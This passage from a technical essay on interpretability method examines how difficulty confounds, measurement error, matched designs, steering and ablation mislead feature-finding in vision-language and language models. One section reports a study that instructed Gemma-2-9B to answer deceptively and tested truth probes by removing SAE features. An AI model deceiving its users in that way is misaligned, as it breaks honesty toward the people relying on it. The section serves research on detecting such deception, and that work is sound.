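So far, the researcher has known the size of every object exactly. Suppose instead that her measurements put a random fifth of the images in the wrong size group. The group she calls large now contains 400 large objects and 100 small ones, and the group she calls small contains 400 small objects and 100 large ones.

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Score |
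|---|---|---|---|
| Measured as large | fires on 298 of 410 (72.7%) | fires on 42 of 90 (46.7%) | 0.260 |
| Measured as small | fires on 112 of 290 (38.6%) | fires on 48 of 210 (22.9%) | 0.158 |

The average score within the groups is 0.209, compared with 0.286 before the adjustment, so nearly three quarters of the false effect remains after she controls for measured size. In the group measured as large, 88% of the correctly answered images actually show large objects, but only 44% of the incorrectly answered ones do, and the feature picks up this difference.

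More accurate measurements help, but some of the effect remains even when few images are in the wrong group.

| Images in the wrong group | Correlation of measured with true size | Average score within groups | Share of the false effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.077 | 27% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.133 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.209 | 73% |

A correlation of 0.6 is higher than any of the three that Gjølbye and colleagues found between their fitted difficulties and outside labels, so it isn't unusually low. Regression and residualizing have the same weakness, because they too remove only what the measured variable can predict. Collecting more images doesn't help either, because with 1,000 images the score of 0.209 is already about six standard errors above zero.

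A researcher who knows the error rate can correct for it. If she checks a few hundred images by hand, she might find that a fifth are in the wrong group. Of the 700 correctly answered images, 410 were measured as large. If L of the 700 really are large, then 0.8L + 0.2(700 − L) = 410, so L = 450, which is the true number. The same calculation for every cell recovers the original table and a score of zero.

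This correction assumes that the errors are random. But software that measures objects probably makes more mistakes on dim or cluttered photographs, where the VLM also makes more mistakes, and a single overall error rate can't correct for that.

### Measures of difficulty for images

Photographs rarely come with anything like the AMC scores, so a researcher usually has to combine cruder measures.

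| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Box area | Divide the area of a box around the object by the area of the picture | A bicycle's box is mostly background, and the ratio ignores how many pixels the object has |
| Occlusion | Have people or software estimate how much of the object is hidden | A half-hidden red car still looks red, but half-hidden chairs can be hard to count |
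| Blur | Measure how sharply neighbouring pixels differ around the object | A sharp picture of a plain wall looks blurred, and a noisy picture looks sharp |
| Annotator agreement | Ask several people the same question about the picture | It measures difficulty for people, who can zoom in |
| Other models' error rates | Give the item to several other VLMs | The models may share an encoder, training data or habits |

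The last two measures are also noisy in small samples. Suppose 80% of people would call a coat navy and 20% would call it black. Three annotators would all agree 52% of the time, so about half of such coats would look unambiguous. If half of all VLMs get an item wrong, the error rate among ten of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

Error rates can also go out of date. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small model further on mathematics, its activations became better predictors of human difficulty but worse predictors of scores based on other language models' results. Those scores reflected which problems earlier models got wrong, and may have become less relevant as the model improved.

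One way to reduce the noise is to fit a regression that predicts other models' correctness from box area, occlusion, blur and annotator agreement, then use its prediction as the difficulty score. This pools information from similar photographs instead of relying on ten answers to one of them. The score still misses anything she didn't measure, such as an unusual viewpoint or an object whose colour matches its background.

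### Adjusting too much

Adjusting for an imperfect measure of difficulty leaves part of the false effect in place. Adjustment can also remove a real effect if the measure, such as the model's own success rate, is itself a result of the model encoding the concept poorly.

Using other models' error rates doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Many VLMs use the same vision encoder or closely related ones. If the encoder loses the difference between brushed steel and grey plastic, every model built on it will do badly on photographs of those materials. Their error rates will be high because the encoder represents material badly, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

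The earlier feature, which fires exactly when the model has encoded an object's colour, has a separation score of 0.762. Suppose that other VLMs share the encoder, have the same success rates (96.7% with the encoding and 30% without it), and otherwise make independent errors. Grouping the images by whether one of these VLMs is right lowers the average score to 0.58, and grouping them by how many of ten are right lowers it to about 0.01. With more models, the error rates show more accurately whether the encoder captured the colour, so grouping by them removes more of the real effect.

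She can reduce the risk by choosing models with different encoders, or by measuring difficulty from the photograph rather than from any model's answer. Even these measures require care, because an object's size can be the reason its colour is poorly encoded.

Some adjustments change the question being asked. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how direct a path a language model's activations took as it wrote out its reasoning, dividing the distance between the first and last points by the length of the path. The paths were less direct on harder problems. But harder problems also produce longer answers, and longer paths tend to be less direct for purely geometric reasons. In a random walk, taking four times as many steps roughly halves the directness. After they removed the part of directness that the logarithm of answer length predicted, the correlation between directness and difficulty on programming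 problems became positive in all six models trained for reasoning, with a median of +0.41. In comparable models without that training, the median was −0.04.

Both signs are correct because the unadjusted and adjusted figures measure different things. Paths on harder problems are less direct overall, but in the reasoning models they are more direct than expected for their length. Since difficulty partly determines answer length, the adjusted figure leaves out any effect that difficulty has through length.

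A researcher can make both mistakes at once if her measure of difficulty is noisy and also depends on the encoding. Adjusting for the error rates of three VLMs that share an encoder would leave in some of the false effect of size, because three answers are a poor measure of difficulty. It would also remove some of the real effect of colour encoding. Her adjusted score could be too high or too low, and she couldn't tell which from the score alone.

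## Comparing like with like

Researchers can rely less on imperfect measures of difficulty by choosing data in which the groups they compare are equally difficult from the start.

### Matching images

A matched comparison uses items that have similar values for the confounders but differ in the variable of interest. To compare correct and incorrect answers, the researcher pairs each photograph the model gets wrong with one it gets right in which the object is about as large, visible and sharp.

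In the 1,000-image example, the model gets 50 images of large objects and 250 of small objects wrong. Pairing each of these with a correctly answered image of an object of the same size makes 300 pairs. The size feature fires on 90 of the 300 images in both the correct and incorrect groups, so its separation score falls from 0.286 to zero.

To do this, she has to discard 400 images, all showing large objects that the model got right. Small objects now make up five-sixths of the data instead of half, so any score mostly describes small objects. For example, the feature that marks whether the model has encoded the colour scores 0.578 over the matched pairs, compared with 0.613 if both sizes counted equally.

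Matching discards the most data where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, because few images have a possible partner there. Suppose she had 300 images at each of the three levels of object size that Huang and colleagues used, where classifiers' average accuracy was 98.8%, 73.5% and 3.4%. She could form about 4 pairs from the easy images, 80 from the medium ones and 10 from the hard ones. Nearly four-fifths of the 900 images would go unused, and she would learn little about very easy or very hard photographs. Matching on occlusion and blur as well would shrink the sample further.

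Measurement errors also affect matching. If a random fifth of the 1,000 images are in the wrong size group, matching on measured size still leaves the size feature with a score of 0.19, about two-thirds of the false effect. But pairs of photographs are easier to check by eye than a regression adjustment. If many pairs show a car in sunlight next to a car in fog, she can see that she forgot to match on lighting.

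### Contrasting the attribute instead of the answer

To find a feature for red, she could also ignore the model's answers and compare red objects with objects of other colours. The earlier feature that fires on 95% of red objects and nothing else scores 0.95 on this comparison, up from zero when right answers were compared with wrong ones.

Object size can still mislead her if it varies with colour. If 80% of the red objects are large but only 40% of the others are, the size feature fires on 68% of red objects and 44% of the rest, for a score of 0.24. She can prevent this with a crossed design, which includes large and small objects of every colour in the same proportions. Without any small red objects or large objects of other colours, she couldn't tell whether a feature responds to colour or size. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, makes the same point about probes for truthfulness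 in language models: if two labels agree on every training example, the data can't show which one the probe has learned.

#### Two objects and two values

In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a crossed design from GQA photographs that each contain two objects with different values of the same attribute. A photograph of a wooden table and a metal chair, for example, yields four claims.

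| | Wooden | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| The table is... | true | false |
| The chair is... | false | true |

Each object appears in one true claim and one false claim, and so does each material. If a(object, material) is a feature's activation on a claim, the difference between true and false claims is

½[a(table, wooden) + a(chair, metal)] − ½[a(table, metal) + a(chair, wooden)]

The separate effects of the photograph, the object and the word for the material cancel out, so a feature for sharp pictures, large tables or the word "metal" scores zero. Effects of particular combinations don't cancel, so a feature for familiar phrases could still score highly if "wooden table" is much more common than "metal table".

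Ma and colleagues made 96 of these quartets for each of three attributes, colour, material and size. They used a language model's review and their own manual checks to confirm that both objects were visible, that each description fitted only one object, and that all four claims were labelled correctly. They settled disagreements without looking at answers from the models they planned to test, which avoids the distortions caused by selecting images according to whether a model answers correctly.

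These checks also make the photographs easier than usual. Nine of the ten VLMs scored between 94.0% and 97.9% on colour. The tenth, Gemma 4, scored 46.1%, which the paper doesn't explain. Such a set is useful for finding features that respond to colour, but it contains few errors to study and provides little evidence about dim or cluttered photographs.

In one test, GPT-4.1-mini chose between a true colour claim and a false one, each written as a short record with uninformative field names. It chose correctly 92.8% of the time when the false claim named the wrong colour, but only 78.7% when it named the wrong object. Both figures cover the same photographs, objects and true claims, so image difficulty can't explain the gap. The model often seems to detect which colours are present but attach one to the wrong object. Labelling the fields "object" and "attribute" raised the scores to 95.7%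 and 89.6% respectively, so the wording caused some of the errors.

Ma and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so nobody has yet used the quartets to study internal features. The activations at the image patches usually don't depend on the text, so a researcher would have to read the activation at the end of each claim, where she would find features for whether the claim fits the picture. To find a feature for metal, she would instead compare the patches on the chair with those on the table, using enough photographs that the metal object is larger or clearer than the other in about half of them.

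For spatial relations, Ma and colleagues reversed the design, keeping the sentence fixed and changing the photograph. For example, "the cup is left of the bowl" is true of one picture in a pair and false of the other. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both and gets exactly one right. When they replaced the photographs with plain grey images, accuracy was 50%, compared with an average of 78.6% for the real photographs.

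Using pairs loses more data, however, because a pair is unusable if either picture fails the checks. Of the 240 candidate images, 211 passed, but these formed only 91 complete pairs out of a possible 120. Rejecting 12% of the images therefore removed 24% of the pairs. Ma and colleagues used the first 48 pairs.

#### Recolouring an object

An edited copy of a photograph keeps the object's shape, size and position, so it matches the original more closely than a photograph of a different object could. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* uses edited copies from a dataset called Visual-Counterfact. The dataset has 493 examples with altered colours, such as a yellow banana turned blue, and 727 in which the usual relative sizes of two objects are reversed.

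The paper measures how far the edit moves the model's activations, ‖h_edited − h_original‖. It then compares this distance for successes, where the model's final scores were higher for the colour shown, and failures, where they were higher for the usual colour. Across ten VLMs, the average distance for successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times that for failures. The difference was statistically significant in four models, and in three of those the distance was larger for failures. Pooled over seven of the models, the distance predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.528.

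The failures therefore don't seem to come from a weaker response to the edit. It's less certain that the response represents the colour, because the distance reflects every effect of the edit, including any traces left by the software. Linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.865 a tenth of the way through every model tested, but the paper acknowledges that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test more directly whether the attribute itself is encoded.

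The paper's method of identifying failures also has a problem. Judged by its final scores for the two colour words, InternVL2 fails on 43% of the images. But in the paper's steering experiment, its accuracy before steering is 83.6% on 293 of the same images, and the choice of images can't account for so large a gap. The model may answer some of the "failures" correctly, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

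The edited pairs also allowed a causal test, in which each model was run on the blue banana with its activations at one layer replaced by those from the yellow banana. In nine models, this changed 60% to 84% of all answers from the colour shown to the usual one. Replacing only the activations at the image tokens had almost the same effect in most models, while replacing only those at the last token changed at most 1% of answers. So at these layers, the model still draws on the image tokens for the colour. The test doesn't identify a colour feature, because it replaces everything that differs between the two pictures.

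To find something narrower, the paper averages over many pairs and uses the difference as a steering direction:

d = h̄_edited − h̄_original

It also trains an SAE and scores each feature j by

s_j = |z̄_j(edited) − z̄_j(original)| × ‖w_j‖

where z̄_j is the feature's average activation and w_j is its direction in the decoder. The paper amplifies the 50 highest-scoring features that are more active on edited images and suppresses the 50 highest-scoring ones that are more active on the originals. The table shows the effect on 293 edited images that the paper had not used to find the direction or the features.

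| Model | Accuracy before steering | Change with the average difference | Change with SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 86.0% | +1.4 points (6 fixed, 2 broken) | +2.0 points (6 fixed, 0 broken) |
| InternVL2 | 83.6% | +3.4 points (16 fixed, 6 broken) | +3.8 points (14 fixed, 3 broken) |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4% | +3.4 points (11 fixed, 1 broken) | +2.0 points (8 fixed, 2 broken) |

The net gains are only 4 to 11 images, and some of that improvement is probably luck. These are the best results from five layers and several steering strengths, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of images for choosing the layer and strength.

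Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the direction represents colour. If bananas go from yellow to blue and frogs from green to red, averaging over the pairs mixes the individual colours together. In every edited image, the object has an unusual colour and software has altered the picture. Amplifying a feature for "unusual colour" could help a model name blue bananas and make it misname yellow ones, but the paper reports no steering results for the original images.

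A more balanced set would include blue bananas and yellow blueberries. The blue group would contain edited bananas and original blueberries, and the yellow group original bananas and edited blueberries. Both groups would have the same mix of fruits, edited pictures and unusual colours, so those differences would cancel when the researcher compared blue with yellow. She could also run the originals through the editing software without changing their colour, to check whether the software leaves traces that a feature could detect.

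Edited images are a less convincing test of size, because when the question changed from which object is bigger to which is smaller, the models' answers agreed with their original judgements only 48% to 54% of the time. The paper suggests that the models may be responding to keywords instead of comparing the objects.

### Comparing one kind of failure with another

A researcher who wants to explain a particular error can compare it with other errors as well as with correct answers. Suppose she is studying why a VLM calls green bananas yellow. A feature for poorly visible objects may be more active on these errors than on correct answers, but it should be about as active on other colour mistakes where the object is just as hard to see.

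*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison for robots. The models studied take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Sometimes the robot closes its gripper on empty air and then moves to the plate as if it were holding something, which Lee and colleagues call state hallucination. They sort the robot's attempts into clean successes, failures with a hallucination and failures without one.

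For each SAE feature, they average the activation over one region of the scene, such as the gripper, and take its highest value during each attempt. Let S, H and O be the averages of these values over clean successes, hallucination failures and other failures. The basic score is

H − ½(S + O)

A feature that fires at strength 1 only in hallucination failures scores 1. A feature that tracks general difficulty, firing at strength 1 in both kinds of failure, scores 0.5. Both features would score 1 under H − S, which leaves out the other failures. Under H − O, which compares only the two kinds of failure, the difficulty feature would score 0.

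Lee and colleagues don't use H − O alone. To select the features they will suppress, they add it to the basic score and subtract a score for association with success, S − ½(H + O). The total simplifies to

2.5H − 1.5S − O

With this formula, the hallucination feature scores 2.5 and the difficulty feature scores 1.5. The difficulty feature's score is now 60% of the hallucination feature's, up from 50% under the basic score. Subtracting the success score adds back more of the difficulty effect than H − O removes. A difficulty feature that fires slightly more than 1.67 times as strongly as this one would outrank the hallucination feature, and Lee and colleagues keep only the top five combinations of feature and region.

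They then retrained the models to suppress these features and to strengthen features associated with success. Averaged over two simulated benchmarks, the share of attempts with a hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and clean successes rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. When they selected features with the basic score alone, the hallucination rate was 39.9%. They take this as evidence that the extra terms help select better targets.

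The 6.4-point difference is weak evidence for that. The published percentages are consistent with 50 attempts on one benchmark and 105 on the other. If the attempts were independent, the difference would be about one standard error. Lee and colleagues also removed H − O and the success score together, so the result can't show whether the comparison with other failures helped. Their plots of individual features include only clean successes and hallucination failures, so they don't show how active those features are in other failures.

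The comparison needs a second group of failures that is large enough and about as difficult as the first. Before retraining, only 14% of attempts on one benchmark and 21% on the other were failures without a hallucination. In the 1,000-image example, suppose that 150 of the model's 300 errors name the object's usual colour and all involve small objects, while the other 150 involve 100 small and 50 large objects. The size feature would fire on 20% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its lower activation on the first group would look like a sign that the model was relying on the usual colour.

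### Right and wrong answers to the same question

A researcher can also hold difficulty fixed by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. She can get such pairs by sampling several answers to each question at a temperature above zero. She can then read the activations at or after the answer, where they can differ between attempts.

Lu did this with four language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B). The questions were 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 items of the form "Who acted as [character] in the movie [movie]?" Each model answered each question eight times. If a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu drew one of each at random and read the activation at the last token of each answer.

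Lu separately asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. He kept a pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to "yes" or to "no" for both answers. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the film questions.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A: 769 | B: 143 |
| Wrong answer | C: 370 | D: 542 |

Correctness and endorsement are still related in these pairs. The model endorses 84% of its correct answers and 41% of its wrong ones. Suppose correctness shifts the activation by +c for a correct answer and −c for a wrong one, and endorsement shifts it by +j or −j. The average difference between correct and wrong answers is then

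2c + 2(0.84 − 0.41)j ≈ 2c + 0.87j

The difference in endorsement rates ranged from 10 to 51 percentage points across the four models and two subjects. A direction fitted only to correctness therefore includes a large share of the model's judgement of its own answers.

To separate the two, Lu used the average activation μ in each of the four cells:

correctness direction = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

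judgement direction = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

The first compares correct with wrong answers that received the same judgement, and the second compares endorsed with rejected answers that were equally correct. (*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* uses a similar four-way split, with confidence in place of judgement.)

Lu fitted these directions and the correctness-only direction on one subject, then tested them on the other. The test used only answers where correctness and judgement disagree (cells B and C). The table shows the AUROCs, averaged over the middle and later layers.

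| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness-only direction ranks wrong but endorsed answers higher | Separated correctness direction ranks correct but rejected answers higher | Judgement direction ranks wrong but endorsed answers higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.722 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.653 | 0.368 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | 0.794 | 0.222 | 0.823 |
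| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | 0.567 | 0.434 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | 0.721 | 0.286 | 0.708 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | 0.788 | 0.215 | 0.781 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.874 | 0.167 | 0.928 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.686 | 0.441 | 0.776 |

The correctness-only direction scored above 0.5 in all eight tests, so holding the question fixed had left the model's own judgement as a confounder.

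Averaging within each judgement didn't fix this. The separated correctness direction scored below chance in every test, with seven of the eight 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5. Even on new questions from the subject Lu had fitted it on, it scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, at 0.693.

One possible reason is that c and j point in similar directions. Within one subject, the average difference between cells B and C is 2c − 2j, and its product with the separated direction 2c is

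4(‖c‖² − c·j)

This is negative whenever c·j is larger than ‖c‖². The averaging balances the labels, but it doesn't make the correctness direction perpendicular to the judgement direction. The label "endorsed" may also be too coarse. If the model assigns 99% confidence to its correct answers and 75% to its wrong ones, a comparison of endorsed answers will still partly reflect its judgement.

The separated direction contains some information about correctness, even though it scores below chance on these conflicts. When Lu compared answers to the same question across all four cells, the direction's score rose with both correctness and endorsement. But its coefficients were 0.35 to 0.69 for endorsement and only 0.10 to 0.23 for correctness, so endorsement has the larger effect when the two disagree.

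The judgement direction still outperformed the separated correctness direction when Lu estimated both from differences within each question, and when he adjusted for the answer's length and probability. It also stayed ahead, by at least 0.198, when he matched the answers in cells B and C on the combined length of question and answer, though matching kept only 18% to 81% of those answers.

The design uses up a great many questions. Depending on the model and subject, between 3% and 43% survived to the analysis. If a model has probability p of answering correctly each time, the chance that eight attempts include both a right and a wrong answer is

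1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.99 or 0.01. The remaining questions are mostly ones the model sometimes gets right, and Lu's confidence threshold narrows them further. As he points out, the results don't show how often correctness and judgement conflict in ordinary use.

The researcher could also ask a VLM the same question about the same photograph several times. If it sometimes said "black" and sometimes "navy", the size and lighting of the coat couldn't explain the difference between attempts, but the words themselves could. She would therefore need photographs in which "black" is the right answer and others in which it is wrong. In most VLMs, any feature she read at the image patches would be equally active in every attempt, so this design can show how a model chooses an answer but not how it encodes the colour of the coat.

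## What steering and ablation can settle

Even a carefully matched comparison can't show whether the model uses a feature. Steering and ablation test this directly, but they show only what a particular edit does, which often isn't enough to determine what the feature represents.

### Suppressing features linked to errors

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* combines a correctness contrast with ablation. It gives Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions from the benchmark MMLU, and uses half to find features and half to check the results. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities p₁ to p₄ that the model gives the four answers:

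H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when each has 25%. The paper labels the lowest-entropy quarter of questions "confident" and the highest-entropy quarter "uncertain", and leaves out the middle half.

An SAE feature counts as linked to uncertainty if it is more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones. It counts as linked to incorrectness if it is more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. Features that pass only one of these tests are "pure uncertainty" or "pure incorrectness" features. The paper calls features that pass both "confounded", meaning only that they are linked to both variables.

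| | Pure uncertainty | Pure incorrectness | Linked to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features found in Llama | 700 | 255 | 102 |
| Features found in Gemma | 7,766 | 3,778 | 934 |
| Llama features that keep their label if the cutoff is the median entropy | 38.7% | 7.5% | 90.2% |

The next step was to suppress up to five features per layer from each group, one at a time. Of the 137 pure incorrectness features tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy when suppressed. The average change was −0.03 percentage points, or about two questions in 7,000. In Gemma, 42% of 195 features had no effect, and the average change was −0.01 points.

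The paper concludes that these features are inert, but some may never have had a real link to errors. It used a threshold of p < 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. About 2.5% of unrelated features would pass with the right sign by chance, so 10,000 unrelated features would produce about 250 passes, close to the 255 found in Llama. Chance probably doesn't explain all of them, because most features that lost their label at the median cutoff moved to the group linked to both variables instead of dropping out. Suppressing one feature at a time can also miss a signal that several features share.

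Pure uncertainty features mattered much more. Suppressing the most influential one lowered accuracy by 10.21 points in Llama and 8.70 in Gemma. The Llama feature was in layer 31, at the end of the network, so it may simply have helped the model produce an answer letter.

Of the features linked to both variables, the paper kept only those whose suppression lowered average entropy without lowering accuracy. It then suppressed them together on the held-out questions. The control used the same number of randomly chosen active features per layer and the same screening.

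| | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random features | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Features linked to both (55 in Llama, 39 in Gemma) | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Llama's gain of 1.1 points is about 77 questions, and Gemma's gain is 14 questions. If n answers switch between right and wrong at random, the net change has a standard deviation of √n. Gemma's gain would exceed two standard deviations only if fewer than 49 answers had switched, so it could easily be luck.

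Entropy fell much more than accuracy rose. If every question had the average entropy, measured with natural logarithms, and the three rejected answers were equally likely, the probability Llama gave its chosen answer would have risen from about 76% to about 96%. Its accuracy rose from 62% to 63%. The suppressed features seem to have kept the model from being badly overconfident, although the paper describes them as harmful to output quality.

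Membership in this group is also a poor guide to what a feature does. In the paper, screening for lower entropy alone let through 31 more of Llama's 102 features. Suppressing them along with the original 55 turned the gain of 1.1 points into a loss of 10.78.

Difficulty could explain much of this. The paper acknowledges that its "pure" features may still encode question difficulty or subject, because comparing answers at equal confidence doesn't make the questions equally hard. If a feature responded to hard questions and the model used it to hedge, the feature would be more active on uncertain answers and on wrong ones, and suppressing it would make the model more confident. The features linked to both variables behaved this way, so the ablation can't rule out that they represent difficulty.

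### Why activations don't determine the effect of an edit

Researchers usually select features from the activations that ordinary inputs produce, but steering can create combinations of values that those inputs never produce. Suppose two entries of an activation, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every photograph. The model's output could be x₂, x₁ or 5x₁ − 4x₂, which are all equal on every photograph. Raising x₁ alone by 1 would change the output by 0, 1 or 5, respectively. No score that uses only the recorded activations and outputs could show which of these changes would occur.

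Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let F(x) be the output for activation x, and let ζ be a direction perpendicular to every difference between the observed activations. For any observed activation x₀, the function

F(x) + ζ·(x − x₀)

matches F on all the data. But the average effect of an edit with mean ū differs by ū·ζ between the two functions, and this can be any number if ū points partly outside the observed differences. In their own evaluation, each group had at most 11 prompts, so the differences covered at most ten dimensions. The typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside them.

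A researcher who can run the model has more to go on. She can compute the gradient ∇F, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation. For a small edit Δ, the average effect is approximately

α = E[Δ·∇F]

which takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from linear probes in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. Among features selected for large probe coefficients, small steering edits typically had only 0.25% to 0.76% of the effect that the coefficient implied. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases where there was one, compared with 17% to 35% for the probes.

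The probes' figures are below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probes read only the last token, and many features fire only on earlier ones. In three of the four models, about 30% to 37% of the features selected by one standard method had a measurable estimated effect, but the probe's prediction was at or near zero. The results therefore don't show that probes usually point in the wrong direction. The gradient estimate was also off by more than half for most features when steering was five times as strong as a feature's highest observed activation.

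#### Reading the truth and changing the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that detects whether a factual statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to each statement with "True" or "False". They then ranked the SAE features at one layer by several measures and removed 16 at a time. Each set in the table contains the top features on the stated measure, except for the random set.

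| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Direction close to the probe's | 6.1% |
| Steep gradient of the model's output | 5.4% |
| High on both | 12.1% |
| Contribution to the probe's output, including how strongly the feature fires | 17.6% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something along it. But the features closest to that direction accounted for only part of this effect. Removing them had a smaller effect than removing the features high on both measures, even though they made up more of the activation's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%).

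The poor result for gradients doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by gradient size alone, whereas the estimate α multiplies the gradient by the size of the edit. A feature that never fires can have a large gradient even though ablating it does nothing.

The direction of the flips is harder to interpret. In one run of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times before any features were removed. Removing the features high on both measures changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". That is 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" answers, a much smaller contrast than the 86 to four, whose consistency Tiwari and colleagues regard as a sign that the features are causal. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so removing the features didn't make the model more honest.

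Removing more features can also hide an effect. The flip rate rose to 31% when 96 of the shared features were removed, but fell to 10% when all 126 were, because the last features removed pushed answers in the opposite direction. A researcher who removed only the full set would have greatly underestimated the effect of some features.

### When steering helps for another reason

Steering can also raise accuracy through a feature that doesn't represent colour, such as the earlier signal for "the object is clearly visible". Suppose that in 100 of the 300 errors in the 1,000-image example, the VLM has encoded the right colour but answers with the usual colour for that kind of object. If turning the signal up fixes 60 of these without causing new errors, accuracy rises from 70% to 76%.

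The signal would pass most of the tests described so far. It predicts correct answers, and changing it changes the answers, while changing random features does not. Yet it carries no information about an object's colour. The same could be true of a confidence signal.

Some of the earlier results have similar explanations. The steering feature for correct programs mostly promoted spaces, tabs and comment marks. The direction fitted to correct answers largely followed the model's own judgement, and the direction from recoloured photographs could have amplified a signal for unusual colours.

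A better test is whether the researcher can choose which wrong answer the model gives. If one edit changes the model's answer from "red" to "blue" and another changes it to "green" on the same photograph, image clarity can't explain the difference.

### Turning one colour into another

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tried this with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used three methods to derive a direction for each of six colours from synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. The first was to train a probe to detect the colour. The second was to average the activations for that colour and subtract the overall average. The third was to adjust the probes so that their directions fitted a common structure of colours and shapes.

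To change red to blue, they edited the vector h at every visual token:

h′ = h − (h·v_red) v_red + (h·v_red) v_blue

This removes the part of h along the red direction and adds the same amount along the blue one. A token with nothing along the red direction stays the same. They applied the edit to 60 real photographs, ten for each colour, and tried all five other colours on each, for 300 edits per model. The table shows how often the model then named the new colour.

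| Method | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Adjusted probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Average activation | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

If the edits had made each model pick one of the other five colours at random, they would have succeeded 20% of the time. The actual rates of 85% to 96% are strong evidence that the average directions carry information about particular colours. Most probes failed, which again shows that a direction that detects a property well can be poor for changing it. Part of the gap between the probes and the averages may come from the training pictures, since the probes learned from scenes with several shapes and the averages came from pictures with one.

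Savietto and colleagues also built directions for combinations such as "red square" and tested them on synthetic pictures with several objects. An edit succeeded only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one, and did not change its report of a third. The average directions succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen, 75.3% for Gemma and 35.9% for InternVL, while plain probes succeeded in at most 2%. This is close to a test of specificity, but they did not run an equivalent check on material or number for the colour edits on real photographs, or compare those edits by object size.

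#### Smaller effects at the word for the object

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* used photographs of red, blue, white and black objects and edited the activation at the question's word for the object. The edit added five times the difference between the average activations for the new colour and the old one. The paper also added random directions of equal length to the same activations and subtracted how often those produced the target answer.

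For the six VLMs with complete published results, the largest effects were in early layers and ranged from 7.8 to 10.7 percentage points. This is far below the rates Savietto and colleagues found, but the two experiments changed different parts of the input. An edit at one word leaves the original colour in all the visual tokens, where it is still available to the model.

The effect disappeared in all ten VLMs tested when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step," but the direction may still have been working. On the same paper's object-location questions, this prompt also reduced InternVL3-8B's immediate answer changes to zero, yet the edit still raised the target answer's score. Three other models with little or no immediate effect lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy when they wrote out their full responses.

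The location questions had stricter controls. A real location direction changed answers more than a random one did, by a maximum of 8 to 33 points depending on the model. Moving the activation along the wrong axis gave −1.8 to +3.1 points, and applying the right direction at an unrelated word gave −1.7 to +0.6. The paper didn't repeat these controls for colour, and it didn't test size, shape or material.

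### A specificity test for colour

A researcher could combine the strongest parts of these designs. She would start with photographs of red and blue objects for which the model correctly answers questions about colour, material and number, with the same mix of small, medium and large objects in each colour. She would find colour directions on one set of photographs, fix the strength of the edit, and then test it on another set. With SAE features, she would suppress the candidate for red and turn up the one for blue.

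The table shows what different kinds of signal should do to a photograph of a red object.

| Question | Colour edit, red to blue | Turning up a clarity or confidence signal | Turning up a signal for saying "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is it? | Becomes "blue" | Stays "red" | Becomes "blue" |
| Is it the same colour as a ripe tomato? | Becomes "no" | Stays "yes" | Stays "yes" |
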